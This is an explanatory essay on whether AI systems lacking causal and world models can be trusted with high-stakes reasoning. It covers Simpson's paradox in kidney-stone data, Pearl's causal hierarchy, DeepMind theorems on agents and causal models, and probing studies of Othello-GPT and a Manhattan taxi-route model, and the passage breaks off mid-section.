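# Can AI Systems Without Causal and World Models Be Trusted With High-Stakes Reasoning, and Can Benchmarks Tell?

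## What causal models and world models are, and why trust might depend on them

A causal model represents what causes what, so one can use it to work out what would happen if something changed. A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how one leads to another. AI researchers disagree about whether today's systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain either kind of model, and about whether anyone should rely on a system without them when mistakes could cause serious harm. High test scores have not settled either question, because a system can reach a right answer in more than one way. Hospital figures from 1986 show how much having a causal model can matter.

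### Two treatments for kidney stones

In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986), Charig, Webb and colleagues compared ways of removing kidney stones in 1,052 patients. They counted a treatment as a success if after three months the stones were gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery (treatment A) succeeded in 273 of 350 cases, or 78%. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), which removes the stone through a small puncture, succeeded in 289 of 350, or 83%. B also cost Britain's National Health Service just over half as much. On these numbers, most people would choose B.

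Peters and Pfister (2017), in *Compute Interventions*, a teaching notebook on causal statistics, split the same 700 patients by the size of their stones:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (357 patients) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones (343 patients) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients (700) | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large stones but worse overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. The reversal arose from how doctors assigned the treatments. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) points out that they knew how large each stone was and tended to give the less invasive treatment B to patients with the milder condition. Small stones made up 77% of B's cases and only 25% of A's. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes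 them correlate whether or not one affects the other.

Someone choosing a treatment wants to know something that the bottom row does not contain, namely what the success rate would be if every patient had A, and what it would be if every patient had B. The notation do(T = A) stands for setting the treatment to A from outside, whatever the doctors would have chosen. Under such a policy the mix of stones would be the mix among all 700 patients, 357/700 = 0.51 small and 343/700 = 0.49 large. Within each size group the success rate of A would stay where it was, provided that nothing except stone size had influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. So:

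P(success | do(T = A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.475 + 0.358 = 0.833

P(success | do(T = B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.442 + 0.337 = 0.779

A now leads by 83% to 78%, the reverse of the raw comparison. This calculation is the back-door adjustment, and in general form it reads

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The raw success rate averages the same group rates with different weights: P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x). For A, that gives 0.931 × 0.249 + 0.730 × 0.751 = 0.78. The formulas differ only in the last factor, which here is the share of each stone size among patients who got the treatment rather than among all patients.

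The name comes from a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect: from stone size to treatment, from stone size to success, and from treatment to success. The arrow from treatment to success represents the effect one wants to measure. A second path, the back door, also connects the two. It runs from treatment backward along the arrow to stone size, then forward to success. Comparing patients with stones of the same size closes this path. The variables one adjusts for must close every back door and must not include anything that the treatment affects.

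That last condition can reverse the advice. Suppose every count in the table stayed the same, but the two rows stood for low and high blood pressure an hour after the operation. Blood pressure would then be something the treatment changes on its way to helping or harming the patient. No back door would run through it, and if there were no other confounder, the raw comparison would be the right one and B the better choice. The advice depends on the direction of the arrows, which adding more patients to these records would never reveal.

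In the real data, the raw gap between A and B is small enough to be chance by the usual 5% standard, and the adjusted figures don't hold if, say, patients' general health also influenced the doctors' choice of treatment. Charig and colleagues also found a 92% success rate for another treatment, which breaks up stones with shockwaves from outside the body. That figure has the same weakness as the 83% for B, because both depend on which patients the doctors picked.

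### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these onto the rungs of a "ladder of causation". In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues rename it the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and describe its levels as seeing, doing and imagining. Association, the lowest rung, concerns what one can expect after observing something, such as how often patients who had B recovered. Intervention concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, such as how many patients would recover if everyone had B. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether a patient who had B and did not recover would have recovered with A.

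A structural causal model can answer all of these. It consists of one line for each variable, stating how that variable gets its value from its direct causes and from a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out:

- size := U₁
- treatment := f(size, U₂)
- success := g(treatment, size, U₃)

To answer a question about association, we run the lines as they stand and look at the results. For a question about intervention, we replace the treatment line with "treatment := A", leave the others alone and run the model. For a counterfactual, we first infer from what happened to this patient which values of the noise terms are possible. We then keep those values, replace the treatment line and run the model again.

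The last step up the ladder needs more knowledge than the step before it, as the same data show. Consider a patient with a large stone for whom B failed. Among large stones, A succeeds 73.0% of the time and B 68.75%. Suppose that stones vary in difficulty, and that A clears every stone B would clear plus a few harder ones. Then A would rescue 4.25 of every 31.25 failures of B, so this patient would have had a 14% chance of success with A. Suppose instead that, among large stones, whether A succeeds is independent of whether B does. Then the chance would have been 73%. Both models fit the hospital's records, and both would fit a perfect randomised trial of the two treatments. But a court deciding whether the choice of B harmed this patient would get very different answers from them.

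Statisticians call a causal quantity identifiable when the available data and assumptions determine it uniquely. Given the arrows above, each treatment's effect on the overall success rate is identifiable, but the single patient's outcome is not. A reasoner with a causal model can detect when a quantity is not identifiable and abstain, meaning it declines to answer. In high-stakes use, that ability may be as valuable as answering correctly.

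*Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (2025) reviews Pearl's language alongside rivals such as the potential-outcomes approach, which assigns each patient one outcome under A and another under B, only one of which can be observed. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that structural causal models and the do-notation are convenient but unnecessary, because ordinary probability is enough if one writes down "the probability of everything", including what happens under the intervention. This dispute matters little for the question of trust, because in any notation the answer about kidney stones requires an assumption about how doctors chose treatments, which the success rates do not supply.

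### World models

A street map is about the simplest world model. Its states are the junctions where a driver can be, and its transitions are the turns that lead from one to the next. A driver with the map can plan a route between two places even if nobody has driven between them before. If a road closes, the driver can cross it out and plan again. A driver who has only memorised directions may do just as well while every road is open but get lost when one closes.

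In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by acting and receiving rewards, "world model" has a similar formal meaning. It is a component that takes the current state s and an action a and predicts either the next state s′ or the probability of each possible next state, P(s′ | s, a). Fortune (2026) traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 reinforcement learning paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

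World models and causal models overlap, but they are not the same. The kidney-stone model is causal but not a world model, because it records only which variables depend on which, not how one state follows another. And a world model can predict well while getting causes wrong. For example, a world model trained on the hospital's files might take the patient's record as the state, the treatment as the action and the outcome as the next state. If the record leaves out stone size, the model will predict success in 83% of cases after B and 78% after A. Those predictions stay accurate as long as doctors keep choosing treatments as before, but a planner that used them to pick treatments would pick B, which is worse. The two overlap when a world model correctly predicts the results of actions regardless of why they are taken. Such a model can be used to answer questions about interventions, at least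 for the actions it covers.

Many researchers use "world model" more loosely, and in several ways. The idea is older than AI research. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting, according to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. CNIL's *From language models to world models*, an overview from the French data-protection authority, applies the term to programs that generate playable video-game scenes, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 2. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" now stands for whatever current AI systems lack.

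Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* clears up some of the confusion with a scale devised by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. Andreas uses the solar system as an example. At the bottom is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, gives tomorrow's positions. Only a simulator that computes gravity can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, and of the four only the simulator is also a causal model in the full sense. So a claim that an AI system "has a world model" means little without saying which questions the model is supposed to answer, and people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it has one.

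### Language models, benchmarks and trust

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network reads up to trillions of words from websites, books and computer code and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. After every prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In posttraining, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Many developers also train it on problems whose answers a computer can check.

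This procedure neither requires a causal model or a world model nor rules one out. The text describes experiments, mechanisms and mistakes as well as correlations, and a network might predict it better by representing the things it describes.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed or generated sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A good score may not show understanding. The kidney-stone data, for example, appear often in textbooks, so a language model that recommends treatment A may have worked out the adjustment, or it may have read the answer many times. Critics often call the alternative to reasoning "pattern matching", meaning that a system answers from a question's resemblance to earlier ones, but the phrase covers different things, including plain recall.

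Another is the shortcut, a superficial feature that lets a system predict the right answers in a dataset without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its makers noticed that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when there was a ruler in the picture, because the photographs with rulers in their dataset more often showed malignant lesions. The ruler was useful evidence in that dataset, but it would not help distinguish lesions in a clinic that puts a ruler next to every one.

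The move to such a clinic would be a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Acting on a prediction can also cause one. If the hospital expected treatment B's 83% success rate to hold for everybody and gave B to all its patients, they would differ from the group that produced that figure, and by the adjustment above the success rate would be about 78%. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* warns of this kind of shortfall.

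Trust here means justified reliance on a system's outputs without redoing its work each time. Feeling confident in the system is not enough to justify relying on it. A doctor who checks every recommendation from scratch does not trust the system in this sense, even if she likes it. The more harm an error could do, the stronger the justification needs to be.

### Three answers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI systems without causal and world models should not be trusted with high-stakes reasoning, and that language models are such systems. His June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of entities. He has in mind something like a chess program's record of which piece stands on which square, or a database of people and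 their addresses. Nobody can point to a structure inside a language model that contains everything it holds about a given person. Marcus argues that language models piece answers together from fragments of text, which is why they state falsehoods that any reference work would correct. He concludes that without robust models of the world they "should never be fully trusted". The word "fully" does not rule out supervised use, and Marcus was writing about the systems of mid-2025.

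Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, reaches a similar verdict by considering how AI agents act. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of the agents now on offer can predict the outcome of what they do (Brown University, 2026). He told an interviewer in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* that a system that learns how the world evolves and predicts the consequences of a sequence of actions is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". He wants networks that learn abstract representations from cameras and other sensors, rather than the hand-built structures of older software that Marcus admires. His company, AMI Labs, is developing such networks and promises systems that are "controllable and safe". LeCun has a commercial stake in the argument, since he raised a reported $1 billion for the company, according to *A toddler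 beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

LeCun also limits his position in a way that summaries tend to omit. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and said their weakness is in dealing with the physical world (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, citing Korean coverage). Much high-stakes work, such as reading a patient's file or a contract, falls between these two categories.

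Other researchers reject the premise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict text well enough must learn about whatever produced the text. "This text is actually a projection of the world," he says in a passage that Mitchell quotes, and he holds that the network learns a compressed, abstract and usable representation of that world, including people's hopes and motives. Quanta Magazine lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of such networks, among those with similar views. Millière and Buckner do not go so far, but they reject one argument against this view. The argument infers that a trained model only predicts tokens because training rewarded it for predicting the next token, an inference they call the redescription fallacy. Natural selection similarly rewarded our ancestors for leaving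 descendants, yet people can do algebra. If Sutskever is at least partly right, trust depends on how complete and accurate the learned model is in the domain at hand, and on whether the system uses it when it answers.

The remaining view bases trust on a record of success under proper testing, not on a system's inner workings. Such a record already justifies people's reliance on many things whose workings they cannot follow. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that in medicine verified accuracy should count for more than explanation. In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had defended a related position for computer simulations called computational reliabilism, which holds that a result deserves belief if the process behind it reliably gives correct results. Someone with this view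 can agree with Marcus about what language models lack and still trust one for a task it has reliably done well in testing.

So Marcus and Sutskever disagree about a fact, and London disagrees with Marcus about whether that fact matters. The second disagreement will probably be hardest to settle in cases like the hospital's. A program that had learned only the raw success rates would pass any test that used further records from the same doctors, because treatment B would still succeed 83% of the time in those records. It would fail once the hospital acted on its advice. A defender of tested reliability can fairly reply that this was the wrong test, and that a trial with randomly assigned treatments would have exposed the program. But to know that they need such a trial, the testers must already know that the doctors' choices matter. This is causal knowledge, and here the testers would have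 to supply it themselves. Some researchers make a stronger claim, backed by theorems, that a system which acts well under enough different conditions must already have learned a causal model.

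## What theorems say about acting well without a causal model

This stronger claim rests on two proofs that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024 and 2025. A slightly older theorem seems to count against the claim, because it shows how little a system can learn about causes from observation alone.

### What observation leaves open

Suppose a survey of 100 people finds 50 who take a food supplement, of whom 40 are healthy, and 50 who don't, of whom 10 are healthy. Two different causal models would produce these figures. In Model 1 the supplement affects health:

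- supplement := U₁
- health := supplement, but flipped if U₂ = 1

In Model 2, health affects who takes the supplement:

- health := U₁
- supplement := health, but flipped if U₂ = 1

In both models U₁ is a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, and U₂ equals 1 with probability 0.2.

| Share of people who are healthy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who choose the supplement | 80% | 80% |
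| Among those who don't | 20% | 20% |
| If everyone has to take it: do(supplement = 1) | 80% | 50% |
| If nobody may take it: do(supplement = 0) | 20% | 50% |

Giving everyone the supplement would make many people healthy if Model 1 were true, but would waste the government's money if Model 2 were true. A bigger survey would not help the government decide, because both models predict the same results for every possible survey of this kind.

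The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, generalises the example. For almost every structural causal model, there is another that gives the same probabilities for everything one could observe but a different effect for some intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the formal version, in which the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. Similarly, for almost every model, even perfect experiments would leave some counterfactual, the next rung on Pearl's ladder, unsettled.

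Some causal effects can still be inferred despite the theorem, and it applies only to reasoners who make no further assumptions. The usual way around it is to consider only a restricted class of causal models, as Ibeling and Icard (2021) describe in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. Some analysts justify the restriction with expert knowledge, as we did when we assumed that stone size influenced the doctors' choices. Others argue that it excludes only a negligible part of the possible models.

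Getting the assumptions wrong can be deadly. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that doctors, like those in the kidney-stone hospital, give mostly to patients who will do well on it. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But the drug harms the three quarters of the population who lack a natural resistance to the disease, so a system that prescribed it to everyone because of those figures would cut overall survival from 44% to 25%.

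Choosing a good action often takes less knowledge than predicting every effect, so we can't yet conclude that acting well requires a causal model. If the supplement costs more than any gain in health could be worth, the government should leave it alone under either model. A learning system may also act well by relying on assumptions that aren't about causes. To prove that acting well requires a causal model, one has to assume that a system acts well and derive the model from that.

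### From good decisions to a causal model

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an early attempt at such a derivation with a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved much less than the title states, because the "model" in their proof can be a policy that does the same thing in every state, like a thermostat stuck on one setting.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment whose variables cause one another in some unknown pattern. It may observe some of these variables. A known utility function scores each decision, given the state of the environment. The agent's regret, δ, is the average utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's own policy.

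The environment then changes through a local intervention, which alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the others. The intervention may fix the variable at some value, add two to it, or flip it from yes to no. The change may also be a mixture, in which each of several interventions happens with some probability. The agent receives a description of the change but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret after every such change, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the full causal model of the variables that affect the utility, including those the agent never observes.

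The theorem needs two more assumptions. First, the decision must not affect the parts of the environment on which the utility depends. This holds for classification and prediction but not for most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect that a longer proof could drop the restriction. Second, no single policy can be best under all conditions, because an agent that happened to find such a policy could succeed without knowing anything about the environment.

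The proof works by finding the exact point at which the agent's decision flips. One of the paper's examples, with numbers added here, shows how. A doctor must decide whether to give patients a painkiller. The patients may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither, and no test can detect either disease. Suppose that, for a patient without X, the painkiller does 6 units of good if the patient has Y and 4 units of harm if not. We want to find p, the probability that a patient has Y after somebody cures X, but we can only watch the doctor.

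So we put the doctor in charge of a ward where earlier treatment has removed X from a share q of the patients, and both diseases from the rest. The doctor knows q. On average, the benefit of giving everyone the painkiller is

q[6p − 4(1 − p)] − 4(1 − q) = 10pq − 4.

The doctor should withhold the painkiller when q is small and give it when 10pq exceeds 4. If a doctor who always decides correctly switches at q = 0.5, then p must be 4/(10 × 0.5) = 0.8. Wards where every patient has X give the probability of Y under do(X = 1) in a similar way. If that probability differs from 0.8, X affects Y. Swapping the roles of the two diseases tests whether Y affects X. In larger environments, the proof begins with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backward through their causes.

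An imperfect doctor may switch too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.4 units, the switch could come anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. In general, the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered model may lack arrows whose effects are about as small as the regret, but it contains no false ones.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. Even when they allowed a regret of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated the best decisions and added random errors rather than training agents, so the experiment tested their procedure and not any AI system.

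They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low after any of these changes. Together, the two results mean that learning to cope with all the changes is equivalent to learning the causal model.

### From reaching goals to a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act over many steps and change the state of their environment. The agent is given different goals in the same environment, which has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes.

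A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. One can then work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

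|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

At a depth of 101 and a failure rate δ of 10%, the error for a transition that happens half the time is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The bound shrinks as goals get deeper, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its failure rate stays within δ on deep enough goals. For example, at a failure rate of 90% and a depth of 10,001, the bound is about 0.022.

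The algorithm that extracts the estimates repeatedly asks the agent to choose between two goals. For example, a robot might face a closed door that opens on 80% of pushes. It can press a red button and then push the closed door 50 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a blue button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The buttons only show us which goal the robot has picked. For k = 10, a competent robot presses blue, since the door will probably open about 40 times. We raise k step by step until the robot switches to red, which the best possible robot does at k = 40. The estimate is then (40 − ½)/50 = 0.79. Fifty pushes make a goal of depth 101, as in the calculation above. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole world model without looking inside the robot.

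Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm on agents given between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With bets of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's premise. But each agent had been built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that such a model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour, but it did not test whether agents built without one will form it anyway.

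The paper's second theorem shows that an agent doesn't need a world model if it pursues only goals that its very next step must achieve. We can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's record, even if the record is perfect. For each goal, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. If all actions had the same effects, it could choose at random and still be optimal.

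The two papers' theorems also concern different kinds of model. Suppose that each state in the 2025 setting consists of a patient's temperature and pulse. An agent could reach every goal with a perfect model of how its actions change both, without knowing whether temperature affects pulse or the reverse. An agent that had to cope with outside interference in temperature or pulse would need to know which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. This matters for high-stakes use, where the goal often stays the same (keep the patient alive) while the conditions change.

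### Weaker premises, weaker models

No real system will do well on every goal or after every change. Instead of assuming that an agent can, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes low average regret over a specified set of tests, and it also allows the agent to choose among actions at random. A version of the 2025 result still holds in environments that the agent can fully observe, but it bounds the average error instead of the largest one. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered model gives the effects of interventions, but in general it does not determine counterfactuals.

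Good performance guarantees less of a model when the agent cannot observe everything, as a doctor usually can't. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bet on any event is the same. Someone who only has to bet on whether an operation is more likely than not to succeed doesn't need to tell a 60% chance from a 95% chance, though the difference matters a great deal to patients. To recover the probabilities, one must also offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds, such as a bet that the operation succeeds or a ticket that wins 80% of the time. Nayebi concludes that, in general, an agent needs to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test in order to be competent.

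This helps explain why a high benchmark score does not meet the premises of the DeepMind theorems. The 2024 result requires low regret after every mixture of local interventions, and there are infinitely many such mixtures. The 2025 proof needs only a finite set of goals, but by a count Nayebi gives, that means on the order of 100,000 goals for an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts per bet. A typical benchmark has far fewer questions about a much larger world. Many benchmarks also score one answer at a time under unchanging conditions, and a system can then give the best answer without having learned any probabilities. A good average score on a well-designed set of tests can still be evidence that a system has a model of what those tests cover, and Nayebi's theorems make that inference precise.

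The 2025 theorem gives little assurance about rare events. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, its bound on the error in the estimated probability is about 0.015 at depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's premise and still treat the event as impossible, even if the event is a fatal drug reaction.

### What a missing model implies

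The 2024 theorem supports part of Marcus's case. It implies that if a system's decisions do not encode a good causal model of its environment, its regret must be high after at least one of the changes the theorem covers. This holds for any training method, because the proof assumes nothing about how the agent learned. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, it also implies that no method can guarantee good decisions after every change if the training data and the system's built-in assumptions leave the causal structure open. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that must infer a label from features which the label causes, as a disease causes symptoms. If the classifier learns only from past cases and has to handle every change, its task includes the hidden problem of working out which causes which.

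But the theorem doesn't identify which change will cause trouble, and that change may never happen. For example, a program that had learned only the raw success rates of kidney-stone treatments would predict well as long as doctors kept choosing treatments the same way. The theorem also covers many changes that nobody could carry out, such as making every sick patient healthy and every healthy patient sick. A defender of tested reliability can therefore accept the theorem and still trust a system without a causal model, if there are good reasons to think it will be used in conditions like those of its tests. Those reasons are weakest when the system's own advice changes the conditions, as the kidney-stone program's advice would.

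The theorems also use a weak sense of "having a model". They show only that someone could compute a model from the agent's decisions. A huge table listing the best decision for every change would pass this test, although it belongs at the bottom of Andreas's scale. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show that an agent uses its world model for planning or anything else. In practice, no table could hold so many entries, so a system of manageable size that met the premises would probably have to compute its answers from something more compact. But that need not be the kind of explicit, updatable record that Marcus has in mind.

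Sutskever's side can also use these results. The proofs do not depend on how the agent works, so they apply to language models too. If a system that learned by predicting text kept its regret low across all these changes, that would show that prediction had produced a causal model. The question is whether training on text can produce a system with regret that low.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out that text is full of statements about causes, such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A language model can learn that these words tend to occur together, as it learns any other pattern, and then answer correctly when asked whether smoking causes cancer. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right in this way, by learning correlations between statements of causal fact and repeating the facts without any means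 of deriving them. Such a model may do well on tests about familiar causes but have no basis for answering questions about new ones.

The causal hierarchy theorem seems to support them, since a language model in pretraining only observes text. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of causal models with n variables, the causal information missing from even unlimited observational data grows in proportion to n². The paper gives this as one reason that training a system to predict observations need not teach it the effects of interventions, at least in the worst case.

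However, text also records interventions and their results. Clinical trial reports, laboratory notes and repair manuals all describe what happened when somebody made a change. A learner that only reads these reports still gets experimental evidence from them. Suppose the supplement survey came with one more sentence: "In a trial that assigned people at random, half of those who got the supplement were healthy, and so were half of those who didn't." That sentence would rule out Model 1. The causal hierarchy theorem applies to a learner that has only observational data, so it does not apply to one whose text reports experiments. Language models can also make changes and receive the results themselves, as they do when developers train them to write and run programs.

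This reply defeats the argument that language models cannot, in principle, learn causal models, but it does not show that they do learn them. A network could memorise the outcome of every published trial, as Zečević and colleagues suspect, and still be unable to work out what would happen in a trial nobody has run. Correct answers about smoking or aspirin cannot show whether a network has learned a causal model or only memorised results, because the answers are in its training text. A better test would use a world whose rules are completely known to the researchers but never stated in the training data.

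## Experiments on small models trained in worlds with known rules

Researchers can train small models in worlds whose rules they know, such as board games, street maps and simulated planets. They write a program that follows the rules, use it to generate millions of sequences, and train a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict what comes next. Since they know the true state of the world at every step, they can check whether the network represents it. They can also change the conditions and see what fails. Both are much harder with a language model trained on the web, because nobody can fully specify the world that the web describes.

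### Why legal moves prove little

An obvious test, counting how often the network predicts a legal move, can be badly misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column.

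A model could ignore the board and pick one of the seven columns at random. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, and only one of these 1,001 heights is full. The share of possible boards with no full column is therefore (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. Every move is legal on those boards, so the random model would pick a legal move in more than 99% of states.

The test is weak because it covers only the next move. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 disks, and column 3 holds 995 on one board and 990 on another. Any single move is legal on both boards. Telling them apart requires dropping six more disks into column 3, because the sixth won't fit on the first board. Researchers can get better evidence by testing longer sequences of moves or by looking for a representation of the board inside the network.

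### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, then examined its internals. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT received each game only as a list of squares, such as F4, with nothing to indicate that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours.

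After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Random guessing would often produce illegal moves in this game, unlike in Connect-4. Memorization can't explain the result either. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02% on games that were not in its training data.

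Researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. Here the probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It misclassified 1.7% of squares in the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board from the list of moves.

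That probe was a small neural network. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this was because Othello-GPT encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right about 99.6% of squares, or roughly one wrong square for every four boards.

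A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Both teams therefore edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, on the internal board rather than on the list of moves. Judged by the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors before the edit and 0.10 after the simple edit that Nanda and colleagues used. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

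Othello-GPT therefore has a world model, at least of where the discs are, and uses it to make predictions. But the network doesn't seem to rely on this board representation alone. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board became readable. Few squares are empty by then, and a larger share of those are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods at once.

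The training games also matter. Li and colleagues trained another copy on championship games, and Vafa and colleagues later tested both copies by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The copy trained on random games carried on almost perfectly, while the championship copy failed at once. The championship copy also tended to treat two openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different boards. Random games may teach more because they reach positions that experts avoid. But there were also over a hundred times as many random games, so this comparison can't show whether variety or quantity made the difference.

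Later work has mostly strengthened the original finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to several other language models, and *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) cites it as evidence that the result holds across designs and training setups. For *MetaOthello*, the researchers trained each network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant with conflicting rules, such as one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The networks did not build separate boards for the two games, since a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. Where the rules conflicted, a mechanism in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied, and the researchers could switch it by editing the activations. This matters for language models because they must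 deal with many sets of rules at once.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the 0.01% error rate counts only the network's top prediction. The total probability that Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves rose as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Sampling from the network's probabilities at that point would therefore produce an illegal move about one time in fourteen. Linear probes trained on labelled examples could separate illegal moves from legal ones using the network's activations. A detector that needed no labels ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one only 68% of the time, or about 75% with an improved version, where chance is 50%.

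### A taxi in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested longer sequences instead. They used records of taxi rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by compass directions such as N or SW. One network learned from shortest routes, another from near-shortest routes like those a driver might take in traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

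All the networks did very well by ordinary measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. The shortest-route network found the true shortest route for 97% of the pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in its training data.

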